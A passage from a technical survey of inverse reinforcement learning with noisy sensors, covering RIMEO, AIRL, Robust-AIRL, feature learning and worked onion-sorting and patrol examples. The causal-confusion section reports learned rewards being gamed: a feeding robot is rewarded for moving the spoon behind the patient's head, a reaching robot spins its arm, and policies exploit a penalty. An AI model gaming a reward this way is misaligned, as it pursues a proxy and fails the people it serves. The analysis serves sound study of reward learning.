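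Perimeter patrol has the opposite problem. Its four observation features are moving forward, turning left, turning right and being at $y = 0$ on the map. The four actions and two answers about $y$ give only eight combinations for the task's 496 state-action pairs, so an average of 62 pairs share each combination. Taken literally, the formula would give a perfect sensor a probability of 1 for every reading that shares the true combination. It would also ignore most of what the sensor recorded about the patroller's position, so the learner would have to infer the position from the dynamics and the patroller's likely behaviour. More features would help, but each one adds another independence assumption.

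Arora and colleagues checked independence in the onion task by measuring the correlation between each pair of features. The average was 0.03, and they report an average of −0.14 for patrol. An average can hide strong correlations, because positive and negative ones cancel. The test also used the features' values, whereas the formula needs their *errors* to be independent. If the vision system puts the hand in the wrong place, it will probably misplace the onion in it too. Suppose each of these two features is wrong 30 per cent of the time, always together. The sensor then gets both right 70 per cent of the time, but the formula gives 49 per cent.

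The formula also gives each feature a single reliability, whether or not the feature is present, so it can't represent a camera that misses some blemishes but never reports one on a clean onion. If such a camera misses 24 of the 80 blemished onions in the batch of 100, it classifies 76 per cent of the onions correctly and records 56 per cent as blemished. A learner that assumes the 24 per cent error rate applies equally to blemished and clean onions would correct the recorded share to about 62 per cent, when the true share is 80 per cent.

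### Learning in sessions

A robot watching a sorting line receives demonstrations as a continuous stream, so rerunning the whole analysis whenever more video arrives would take longer each time. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) divides the work into *sessions*. Each session computes new reward weights from the latest demonstrations, the previous weights and a short summary of everything earlier, so the learner doesn't have to keep the old demonstrations.

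They tested this on the patrol task, using a method that handles occlusion but not sensor errors. It was about as accurate as the batch version, which processed all the data at once, and up to four times faster. When the learner could see the whole patrol, it reached the goal undetected in about 65 per cent of runs, but with the batch version it never exceeded 40 per cent. Much of the difference came from runs in which the batch version ran out of time.

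In RIMEO, the summary consists of the number of trajectories so far, the estimated reliabilities and the average feature counts. A session begins by averaging the new confidence scores and updating the reliabilities, starting from their previous values. The product formula turns these into an observation model. The learner then samples possible true trajectories, as in Robust IRL, and counts their reward features. If $N$ earlier trajectories had an average count of $\hat\phi_{\text{old}}$, and $n$ new ones have an average of $\hat\phi_{\text{new}}$, the combined figure is

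$$\hat\phi = \frac{N\hat\phi_{\text{old}} + n\hat\phi_{\text{new}}}{N+n}.$$

The learner fits the reward weights to this combined count and solves the MDP for a new policy. It then waits for the next session. If 30 earlier trajectories average 0.5 and two new ones average 0.8, the combined count is about 0.52.

The old counts keep the corrections that the learner made at the time, so if it later discovers that the camera misses more blemishes than it thought, it can't go back and correct the earlier demonstrations. New data gradually dilute the mistake. The algorithm in Arora's dissertation waits to stop until the gradient has varied little over the last five sessions, so that one unusual session doesn't make it stop too early.

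### The convergence bound

Arora and colleagues give a bound on how much worse the learned weights can explain the demonstrations than the true weights do. With $K$ reward features, $|\Psi|$ observation features and trajectories of at most $L$ steps, it says that

$$LL(\theta_{\text{true}}) - LL(\theta_{\text{learned}}) \le \frac{2K\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \varepsilon_r = \varepsilon + \varepsilon_s + L|\Psi|\varepsilon_o.$$

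Here $LL$ is the average log-likelihood of a trajectory. The three errors come from having a limited number of demonstrations ($\varepsilon$), sampling a limited number of possible true trajectories ($\varepsilon_s$) and estimating the observation probabilities ($\varepsilon_o$). The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta_r$, where $\delta_r$ shrinks as the number of samples grows.

The proof rescales feature expectations to lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon_r$ is an upper bound on the error in them. For trajectories of length 3 and eight observation features, an error of 0.05 in the observation probabilities contributes $3 \times 8 \times 0.05 = 1.2$ to $\varepsilon_r$. The error can't exceed 1 on this scale, so a bound of 1.2 gives no information about it.

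To bring this contribution down to 0.1, the learner would need an $\varepsilon_o$ of about 0.004. With 11 reward features and a 10 per cent chance of failure from this source, the paper's formula gives a requirement of about 215,000 readings. The simulated onion experiment used two trajectories of three steps in each session, or 60 readings over ten sessions. For 60 readings, the formula gives an $\varepsilon_o$ of 0.25 and a contribution of 6.

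The factor in front of $\varepsilon_r$ makes the guarantee weaker still. This factor is 1,200 with the six reward features and the discount factor of 0.99 that Arora and colleagues used for patrol in 2019. A learner with every weight at zero treats all possible trajectories as equally likely. There are at most $496^5$ trajectories of five steps, so this learner falls short by at most $5\ln 496$, or about 31. The bound is therefore useful only if $\varepsilon_r$ is below about 0.026.

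More data wouldn't remove every difficulty. The proof assumes that the average confidence scores approach the true observation probabilities as readings accumulate, which won't happen if the scores measure something else. It also assumes that the error for the other pairs is at most $|\Psi|$ times the error for the recorded pairs. The two-feature example contradicts this. If the true reliabilities are 0.98 and 0.5, and the learner assigns 0.7 to each, its estimate for a fully correct reading is exactly right, at 0.49. But it estimates the probability of misreading only the second feature as 0.21, when the true value is 0.49. That error is 0.28, and the assumption would require it to be zero.

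### How well RIMEO performed

The main baseline, RIFOM, replaces the maximum entropy step with frequency counting. It assumes that the record is correct and sets each feature's probability according to how often the feature appears in the demonstrations. The later steps are the same as in RIMEO, so this is the cleanest comparison in the study. But the frequency of blemished onions in the record is a poor guide to how often the camera misjudges them, so RIFOM isn't a demanding baseline.

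In the first test, Arora and colleagues simulated onion-sorting data with a 30 per cent error rate on three features: whether the onion is blemished, whether it moves to the bin and whether it moves to the table. The other five features had no errors. Over 50 runs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. RIMEO's estimates were closer to the truth than RIFOM's in every session. RIMEO's divergence began to level off after the sixth session without reaching zero. Arora and colleagues suggest this may be due to the independence assumption and the product formula.

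The second test used videos of a person sorting onions. The detector YOLO and the state-recognition network SA-Net labelled the videos and supplied the confidence scores. This test added two baselines, a maximum likelihood IRL method (MLIRL) and AIRL, which learns a neural reward by telling demonstrations apart from the learner's behaviour.

| Method | Learned behaviour accuracy | Average time to converge |
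|---|---|---|
| RIMEO | 96% | 96.7 seconds |
| RIFOM | About 70% | 86.0 seconds |
| MLIRL | Similar to RIFOM, with high variance | Not comparable |
| AIRL | At most 48% | About 8 minutes |

With 22 states, 96 per cent means about 21 correct states and 70 per cent means about 15. The maximum entropy step added only about 11 seconds. Arora and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to RIMEO applying the estimated reliabilities to states and actions that weren't in the demonstrations.

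A simulated Sawyer arm then used each final policy to sort six moving groups of onions, each containing two blemished and two good onions. Recall is the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin, and precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished. The published table appears to have its last two column labels swapped. It lists 12 blemished onions left on the table for the expert, but the expert's stated recall of 58.3 per cent requires 5. A related table in Arora's dissertation gives the same expert counts with the labels in the order that matches this recall. The corrected counts are as follows.

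| Method | Blemished binned | Good binned | Good kept | Blemished kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 100% | 58.3% |
| RIMEO | 8 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| RIFOM | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| MLIRL | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| AIRL | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 55.6% | 41.7% |

The expert missed 5 blemished onions because careful inspection is slow. RIMEO handled 19 of the 24 onions correctly, the same number as the expert.

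These counts are too small to support strong conclusions about the differences between methods. RIMEO and RIFOM differ by two good onions, and a gap at least that large in RIMEO's favour would appear about three times in ten even if they were equally likely to bin a good onion. The difference between RIMEO's 19 correct decisions and AIRL's 13 would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time. As in the marginal MAP test, the robot's own camera may also have caused some of the mistakes.

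AIRL was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn its reward from scratch with a neural network, while RIMEO, RIFOM and MLIRL used the 11 hand-made reward features. Arora and colleagues suggest that AIRL suffered from both noisy data and too few examples. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it didn't test AIRL with clean demonstrations. In a footnote, Arora proposes investigating further by giving AIRL the same hand-made features.

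The third test was a simulated patrol task, with a 30 per cent error rate on moving forward and turning right. RIMEO again estimated the reliabilities better than RIFOM and had the highest behaviour accuracy of the four methods. The paper doesn't report how often the learner got past the patroller.

None of the tests included a learner that was given the correct error rates, so it isn't clear how much of the possible improvement RIMEO achieved. It's also unclear how much the improvement depends on the quality of the confidence scores, because nobody varied their calibration alone.

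### A prior over observation models

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2022), Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi start from labelled recordings instead of confidence scores. They first record the demonstrator in a controlled setting, such as a simulation, where the true state and action are known, and count how often each observation appears for each state and action. These counts define a *Dirichlet prior*, a distribution over possible observation models in which the counts act as earlier observations. The learner then updates this prior with evidence from the real demonstrations.

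Suppose that 30 out of 100 colour readings from a blemished onion were dark in the controlled recordings, so the learner starts with a 30 per cent chance of a dark reading. In the real setting, it estimates that 8 out of 10 readings from blemished onions were dark. Adding these to the earlier counts raises the estimate to $38/110$, or about 35 per cent. If the real setting may differ from the controlled one, the designer can scale down the earlier counts. Reducing them to 3 dark readings out of 10 gives $11/20$, or 55 per cent.

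The method also handles readings that don't come from the demonstrator. For example, a passer-by's blue shirt may look like the robot's blue gripper. Each reading therefore has a hidden label for its source, and the designer lists all the possible sources in advance. The learner samples the states, actions and sources together, updates the observation model and repeats until the model settles. It then refits the reward and starts again, as in EM. Because the observation model can change, the learner can use reflections in a mirror when something blocks its direct view.

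Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, tested an earlier version on a 5-by-5 grid. The learner received 40 readings at each step, divided equally among the demonstrator and the distracting sources, so with 13 distracting sources about three readings per step came from the demonstrator. 80 per cent of the time, the learner gave a reading's true source a probability of 0.6. With this rough information, it did nearly as well as a learner that saw the true trajectories. A learner that attributed every reading to the demonstrator made no errors without distracting sources but quickly got worse as their number increased.

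Bogert and Doshi also simulated a robot sorting onions with three distractions and a mirror. With sensible estimates of each reading's source, the method had a very low inverse learning error after four or more trajectories. The alternatives, including the same method with every source treated as equally likely, didn't improve with more data. The method's success therefore depended on source estimates that they had set by hand, using clues such as whether an onion was close to the gripper.

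The hierarchical model can represent errors that RIMEO can't. It has a separate set of probabilities for each state and action, so it can describe a camera that sometimes misses blemishes but never reports one that isn't there. But it has more to learn, and the controlled recordings have to cover the states and actions that matter. Arora and colleagues discuss this model, but they write that no other IRL method infers an observation model, and they don't compare RIMEO with it.

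### Labelling a sample by hand

For a task as small as onion sorting, it may be easier to measure the error rates than to infer them. Each labelled video frame gives the correct answer for all eight observation features. If each feature is present in half the frames, about 1,050 labelled frames would be enough to estimate a 30 per cent miss rate and a 30 per cent false alarm rate to within four percentage points for every feature. At ten seconds a frame, the labelling would take about three hours. The labels would also show which errors tend to occur together and whether the network's confidence scores are reliable.

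RIMEO is more attractive when the sensor or its surroundings keep changing, because old labels may no longer apply. Even then, a small labelled sample could provide initial values for the reliabilities, much like the controlled recordings in Bogert and Doshi's method. Arora and colleagues start with random values instead.

No direct successor to RIMEO seems to have appeared between 2024 and late 2026. The closest recent work addresses related problems. Parac and colleagues also treat several yes-or-no detectors as independent, but they fix the error rates instead of updating them as the agent learns. Benac and colleagues estimate how much information is missing from a record, not how much of the record is wrong. Arora's own next method no longer needs hand-made reward features, but it again assumes that the observation model is known.

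## How can a reward be learned without hand-designed features, and what does noise do to it?

The 11 reward features in the onion task came from someone who already knew what the sorter cared about. For most tasks, finding such features takes expertise and much trial and error. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, mention a table-tennis project whose features included the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow. When they wrote a cost function by hand for a robot placing a plate in a dish rack, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

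Omitting a feature can do more damage than weighting one badly, because the learner then can't represent part of what the demonstrator wants. Suppose the only feature in the onion task is whether an onion goes into the bin, with nothing for blemishes. If 80 of 100 onions are blemished, a perfect sorter bins those 80, and the learner infers a weight of $\ln(80/20)$, or 1.39, as if the sorter liked binning onions in general. A learner that always takes the higher reward would then bin every onion in the next batch, and more demonstrations wouldn't help. A sensor that reports blemishes no better than chance has the same effect as leaving the feature out.

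Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the effect of missing information on a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Their reward network learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, not from demonstrations. When the network received all the information that the comparisons depended on, the resulting policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the network received no information about the food, the policy succeeded 4 per cent of the time, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so the failures came from the learned reward.

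Benac and colleagues' measure of missing information might warn a designer about such a gap.

### From feature trees to neural networks

Early attempts to reduce the design work still needed a designer to list features, but those features could be simpler. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used regression trees to pick out relevant features from a large collection and join them with "and". In a driving simulation, a law-abiding expert averaged a speed of 2.41, and their method averaged 2.31. Maximum margin planning, a linear method, averaged 1.07 because it had no way to select features and the irrelevant ones overwhelmed it.

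The same researchers, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), treated the reward as an unknown smooth function. The similarity between the rewards of two states with features $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \beta \exp\left(-\tfrac12 \sum_k \Lambda_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2\right).$$

The learner fits a weight $\Lambda_k$ for each feature, and a feature whose weight is near zero has almost no influence. This finds the relevant features and allows them to interact, but a person still has to supply the candidate features.

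Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$. The gradient of the log-likelihood becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \left(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\right) \frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ in the record and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the number that the current reward predicts. If a state appears more often than predicted, training raises its reward. Sensor errors enter through $\mu_D$, just as they entered the linear method through the feature counts.

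One of their tests used a grid of red and blue cells. The reward was positive where exactly four cells in a 3-by-3 neighbourhood were blue, and negative where exactly five were. The network learned this rule well, but the Gaussian process needed more demonstrations because it assumes that similar neighbourhoods have similar rewards. A network with convolutional layers, which combine information from adjacent cells, could learn from each cell's colour without neighbourhood features. It approached the accuracy of a network with ideal features, but only with more data. In 2024, *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* applied the approach to ship docking.

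Deep maximum entropy IRL has to solve a known MDP again after every update. Finn and colleagues avoided this by estimating the predicted behaviour from trajectories sampled from a policy that improved alongside the cost. With 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, their robot placed a dish correctly every time and poured almonds into a cup successfully in 85 per cent of attempts. With a linear cost, it never succeeded at pouring. But when they froze the neural cost and used it to train a new policy for new cup positions, the success rate fell to 34 per cent. The learned cost seems to have worked mainly in situations close to the demonstrations.

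### How AIRL works

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also learns from samples, but turns the problem into one of classification. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a *discriminator* to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner's own policy $\pi$:

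$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The learner already knows $\pi$, so it only has to train $f$, which is usually a neural network.

Each round of training starts with the learner acting under its current policy and collecting trajectories. It then adjusts $f$ so that the discriminator separates these trajectories from the demonstrations. Finally, it improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

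$$\log D(s,a) - \log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This rewards actions that look like the demonstrator's. As the policy gets closer to the demonstrator's, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

To see where this process ends, consider a state that the demonstrator and the learner visit equally often. If the demonstrator's policy is $\pi_E$, the best possible discriminator outputs $\pi_E/(\pi_E + \pi)$. Comparing this with the formula for $D$ gives $\exp f = \pi_E$, so

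$$f^*(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s).$$

The policy then maximizes the average of $\log \pi_E - \log \pi$, which is highest when the two policies are the same. At that point the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

If the demonstrator in the two-option example picks the better option 90 per cent of the time, $f$ is $\ln 0.9$ for that option and $\ln 0.1$ for the other. The difference is 2.20, the same as the weight from maximum entropy IRL.

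In a task with many steps, $\log \pi_E$ is the *advantage* of an action, which measures how good it is compared with the state's overall value, including everything that follows. The advantage depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. If a wall moves, it may still favour the old route. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $h$ absorbs the effects of the future, leaving $g$ as the reward. Provably, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

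One test of AIRL used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run before two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. On the damaged robot, a policy trained on the AIRL reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy copied from the undamaged robot. Separating the reward from the dynamics clearly helped, but the AIRL policy still earned less than half the score of the one trained on the true reward.

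### What AIRL learns from a faulty record

The discriminator has access only to the recorded demonstrations. At the optimum, $\pi_E$ therefore becomes the policy that the *record* appears to show. Suppose the demonstrator produces the pair $\langle s,a\rangle$ with frequency $\rho(s,a)$ and the sensor reports it as $\langle s_o,a_o\rangle$ with probability $P(\langle s_o,a_o\rangle \mid \langle s,a\rangle)$. The recorded policy is then

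$$\tilde{\pi}(a_o \mid s_o) = \frac{\sum_{s,a} P(\langle s_o,a_o\rangle \mid \langle s,a\rangle)\,\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \sum_{s,a} P(\langle s_o,a'\rangle \mid \langle s,a\rangle)\,\rho(s,a)},$$

and, provided some policy can reproduce the record, AIRL converges to $f^* = \log \tilde{\pi}$.

With 30 per cent of readings flipped in the two-option example, the difference between the $f$ values is $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, or 0.66, exactly the weakened weight from before. In the onion example, the camera recorded 24 apparently good onions going into the bin and 20 going back to the table. AIRL would learn a preference of $\ln(24/20)$, or 0.18, for throwing good onions away. Learning the features removes a design task, but it doesn't remove the sensor's bias. (Arora measures this effect as the relative drop in AIRL's behaviour accuracy when its input is noisy.)

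Comparing the demonstrations with the learner's own behaviour creates a further problem when only the demonstrations are noisy. In a simulator, the learner's states are exact, while the demonstrator's states come from a camera and jitter from frame to frame. The discriminator can identify the demonstrations by the jitter alone, and the policy then earns reward for shaking. Impossible movements in the record, such as a patroller passing through a wall, also identify the demonstrations, so the discriminator's output never settles at one half for those movements. Passing the learner's behaviour through the same faulty sensor would remove these clues, but that requires access to the sensor or a model of its errors.

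### When a flexible reward helps

A neural reward may cope better with scattered errors than a separate reward for every state. If a tracker occasionally places the patroller in a cell it never entered, a smooth reward function has to give that cell a value similar to its neighbours', so a few stray readings have little effect. Finn and colleagues encourage this with a penalty on abrupt changes in the cost $c$ along a trajectory:

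$$\sum_t \left[\left(c(x_{t+1}) - c(x_t)\right) - \left(c(x_t) - c(x_{t-1})\right)\right]^2.$$

Smoothing reduces the scatter in the estimates but not a shift they all share. It can also blur a real boundary, like the one between four and five blue cells.

Many varied demonstrations also help a network distinguish what the demonstrator wants from what happened to be nearby. If the errors are unrelated to the reward and the best action is still the most common one in the record, the learner may still behave well in the same task.

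Systematic errors are more dangerous because a flexible network can learn them in detail. Suppose a sorter makes no mistakes at a table with 30 blemished and 20 good onions on each side. The camera detects every blemished onion on the right, but glare makes it miss 24 of the 30 on the left.

| Onions that look good to the camera | Binned | Kept | Learned preference for binning |
|---|---|---|---|
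| Left side | 24 | 20 | +0.18 |
| Right side | 0 | 20 | Strongly negative |
| Both sides together | 24 | 40 | −0.51 |

A linear reward with no feature for the side of the table is fitted to the combined figures, so it correctly favors keeping good onions everywhere. A network that takes position as an input learns to throw good onions away on the left. If more of the onions were blemished, the combined preference could also have the wrong sign, and the network would at least confine the mistake to one side. But the network cannot distinguish the effect of glare from a real difference in what the sorter wants on each side.

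### Letting an algorithm choose the features

A reward can be learned without either a hand-made list of features or a network with thousands of parameters. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start with the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products as features. A policy that matches the averages of these features also matches the mean and covariance of the demonstrator's states.

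To shorten the list of features, they use the maximum entropy assumption that a trajectory's log-probability rises with its reward. They estimate each trajectory's probability from how common its states are in the demonstrations, then keep the features whose totals best predict that probability. Maximum entropy IRL then fits the features' weights. They tested the method on three simulated control tasks, using 100 or 200 demonstrations from a trained policy. The table gives the average total reward (higher is better).

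| Task | Selected features | All candidates | Hand-picked | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −217 | −221 | −214 | −157 |
| CartPole | 455 | 115 | 93 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −135 | −132 | −500 | −74 |

Selection made a large difference only on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart. The hand-picked features are a weak comparison, since a different designer might have chosen better ones. The selection rule can also miss a feature that the demonstrator holds constant. If a demonstrator always keeps a cup perfectly upright, the cup's angle never varies between demonstrations, so it can't be used to predict which trajectories are more probable.

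*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by adding trajectories from a poorly trained policy and labelling them as improbable. It also includes products of three variables and accounts for how one state follows another. On four simulated robots, its rewards had 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for AIRL's network.

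| Robot | Selected features | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 2,236 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

For HalfCheetah, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward across trajectories. The formula is short enough for a person to read and edit. Doubling its coefficient on forward speed raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the average to 0.09, although speeds varied widely within each setting. Someone reading the formula might also spot a term that reflects a sensor fault, which would be much harder in a neural network.

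Neither study tested sensor noise. Squared features are especially sensitive to it because even errors with mean zero increase the average square. If a demonstrator holds a pendulum upright with a typical wobble of 5 degrees, and the sensor adds an independent error of 5 degrees, the recorded wobble is about 7 degrees. The learner would then look for a reward that makes a policy less steady than the demonstrator's optimal.

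### Teaching features one at a time

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022), a person teaches the robot each feature before teaching it the task. To teach "close to the laptop", for example, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away. Bobu and colleagues call this path a *feature trace*, and the robot learns a function that decreases along it. The person never has to give a number, and a trace of 20 states provides 190 pairs of states ranked by closeness to the laptop. The robot then uses demonstrations or corrections to learn how much each feature matters.

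The experiments used a robot arm with seven joints, and the user study took place in simulation because of the pandemic. When the robot already knew some of the features, teaching it the missing one produced a reward that generalized better than one from a deep IRL network. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method still did better most of the time, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices. That difficulty came from imprecise teaching, which is a different problem from perception noise.

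Feature traces should tolerate some kinds of sensor error better than others. Small random errors will mostly misorder neighbouring states and leave distant ones in the right order. A constant error in the laptop's position could cancel out if the robot later uses the same sensor with the same error. But if the sensor can't detect a property at all, the robot can't learn to recognize it from any trace.

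### Rewards that depend on the wrong thing

A learned reward can fit its training data well because it relies on something that merely occurs alongside the real goal, which researchers call *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

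Tien and colleagues looked for this problem in three simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons in each.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance becomes negative behind the head, so the robot earned more reward for moving the spoon there than for feeding the patient. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with success, and the robot learned to spin its arm.

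Errors in the comparisons made the learned rewards worse, even though accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. The rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the new policy visited. A designer who checked only the training data could therefore prefer the worse reward. The errors were in people's stated preferences, not in the robot's sensors.

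Perception noise can cause the same confusion by making the real cause harder to read than something that accompanies it. Suppose half the onions are blemished and the sorter bins exactly those. Nine in ten blemished onions come from a red crate, and nine in ten good ones from a green crate. If the camera judged blemishes perfectly, the crate would add no information. But if it judges them correctly only 70 per cent of the time, independently of the crate, while always reading the crate's colour correctly, the best-fitting preference for binning is

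$$\pm\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \;\pm\; \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \pm 0.85 \pm 2.20,$$

where the first sign depends on the blemish reading and the second on the crate. The crate always outweighs the blemish. If the supplier swaps the crates, a learner that takes the higher reward will be wrong nine times in ten.

Removing irrelevant inputs is the simplest remedy. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number they removed. But someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant, and removing them wouldn't have fixed the feeding task, where the misleading input was a distance that mattered. In the scratching task, more data and a larger network didn't help, but adding a hand-made feature that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch did. Tien and colleagues also penalized the policy for leaving the training data, which made performance worse because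 the robot found ways to exploit the penalty.

AIRL can correct some errors in its reward while it trains. If its policy starts spinning an arm, which the demonstrator never did, the discriminator will learn to recognize the spinning, and the reward for it will fall. This correction ends once training stops and the learner uses the reward in a new environment.

More varied demonstrations can separate a cause from features correlated with it. If the supplier assigned onions to crates at random, the weight on the crate feature in the example would fall to zero, but the weight on the blemish reading would stay at 0.85.

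## Does a learned reward still need a model of the sensor?

AIRL doesn't need hand-made reward features, but its discriminator learns from the recorded demonstrations, so the sensor's errors end up in the reward. *Robust-AIRL*, the last method in Arora's dissertation, is meant to prevent this by replacing the noisy record with sampled guesses at what the demonstrator did. The designer still has to supply the observation model and the dynamics.

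The change affects only the part of AIRL's objective that deals with demonstrations. If $\tilde\tau$ is a recorded trajectory and $\tau$ a possible true one, the discriminator $D$ now maximises

$$\sum_{\tilde\tau} P(\tilde\tau) \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \tilde\tau) \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \log D(s,a,s') \;+\; \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}} P(\tau) \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \log\left(1 - D(s,a,s')\right),$$

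where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of trajectories that the learner generates itself. With a perfect sensor, each record has only one possible true trajectory, and the method reduces to AIRL.

In the two-option example, where the sensor flips 30 per cent of readings, ordinary AIRL learns a reward difference of 0.66 between the options instead of the true 2.20. Suppose robust-AIRL is given the correct error rate and starts with a policy that picks each option half the time. If the policy learns to match each new estimate of how often the demonstrator picked the better option, the estimates are the same as EM's at each step and converge to the true 90 per cent. The policy, which AIRL trains anyway, serves as the learner's current guess about the demonstrator's behaviour.

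### Five factors and a loop

Robust-AIRL draws its guesses by Gibbs sampling, as Robust IRL does. Write $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the true state and action at step $t$, and $\tilde s_t$ and $\tilde a_t$ for the recorded ones. The probability of each possible true state, given the current guesses for everything around it, is proportional to a product of five factors:

$$\underbrace{T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}_{1}\;\underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}_{2}\;\underbrace{T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{3}\;\underbrace{P(\tilde s_t \mid s_t)}_{4}\;\underbrace{P(\tilde a_t \mid s_t, a_t)}_{5}.$$

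The first factor is the chance that the previous step would lead to this state. The second is the chance that the policy would choose the current action there, and the third is the chance that this action would lead to the next state. The fourth and fifth come from the observation model and measure how well the guess fits the recorded state and the recorded action, respectively. For the true action, the sampler needs only factors 2, 3 and 5, since the other two don't depend on it.

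Suppose the sensor in the patrol task records 5 per cent of forward moves as left turns, and it has just recorded a left turn. In this state, the current policy moves forward 80 per cent of the time and turns left 10 per cent. Factors 2 and 5 give $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ for a forward move and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for a left turn, so the left turn looks more likely. But if the next state is one cell ahead, factor 3 almost rules out a left turn, and the sampler will nearly always choose the forward move.

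Each round of training starts by simulating a trajectory from the learner's policy. The sampler redraws the trajectory's states and actions using the five factors, and the discriminator scores the result. These two steps repeat until the running average of the discriminator's raw scores settles. The learner then uses that average to train the discriminator, updates the reward network and improves its policy. New demonstrations arrive in sessions, and each session starts with the reward and policy networks from the previous one.

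The algorithm as printed overwrites the old average before comparing it with the new one, so the difference is always zero and the loop would stop after one pass. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the settings for some experiments allow up to 20 passes.

A second problem is that the printed algorithm redraws the whole batch at once, while standard Gibbs sampling redraws one item at a time. Suppose two neighbouring states each have two equally likely values, and they match 90 per cent of the time. Redrawing one state at a time keeps the match rate at 90 per cent, but redrawing both together, each from the other's old value, eventually lowers it to 50 per cent. The discriminator would then learn from steps that are inconsistent with each other. Arora's released code may differ from the printed version on both points.

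### From grid cells to bell curves

When states are continuous, the sampler can't list every possible value. Arora's first solution divides each dimension of the state into $Q$ intervals, forming a grid. The sampler draws a cell using the five factors, then draws a random point inside it. With $n$ dimensions, the grid has $Q^n$ cells. Ten intervals per dimension give 100 cells for a car described by its position and velocity, but 100 billion for a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state dimensions.

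The second solution treats every factor as a Gaussian. The Gaussian for the dynamics is centred on the predicted next state and has a small variance that the designer chooses. For the policy, the learner samples many actions and uses their mean and covariance. The observation model is centred on the true value, with a variance that reflects the sensor's noise. A product of Gaussians is also Gaussian in shape, so the sampler can compute it directly.

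Suppose the dynamics predict a position of 1.0 with a variance of 0.01, and the sensor reads 1.5 with a variance of 0.05. Each value gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance, which is 100 for the prediction and 20 for the reading. The combined estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 1.0 + 20 \times 1.5}{100 + 20} = 1.083,$$

with a variance of $1/120$, or about 0.008. The sampler draws its guess from this curve, so it will usually fall within 0.18 of 1.083. (The full calculation also includes the policy and the next state.)

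The estimate depends on the designer's choices. It would be 1.25, for example, if the designer set the sensor's variance at 0.01. A constant offset in the sensor is harder to correct, because if every position reads 0.5 too high, the shifted trajectory usually obeys the dynamics just as well as the true one.

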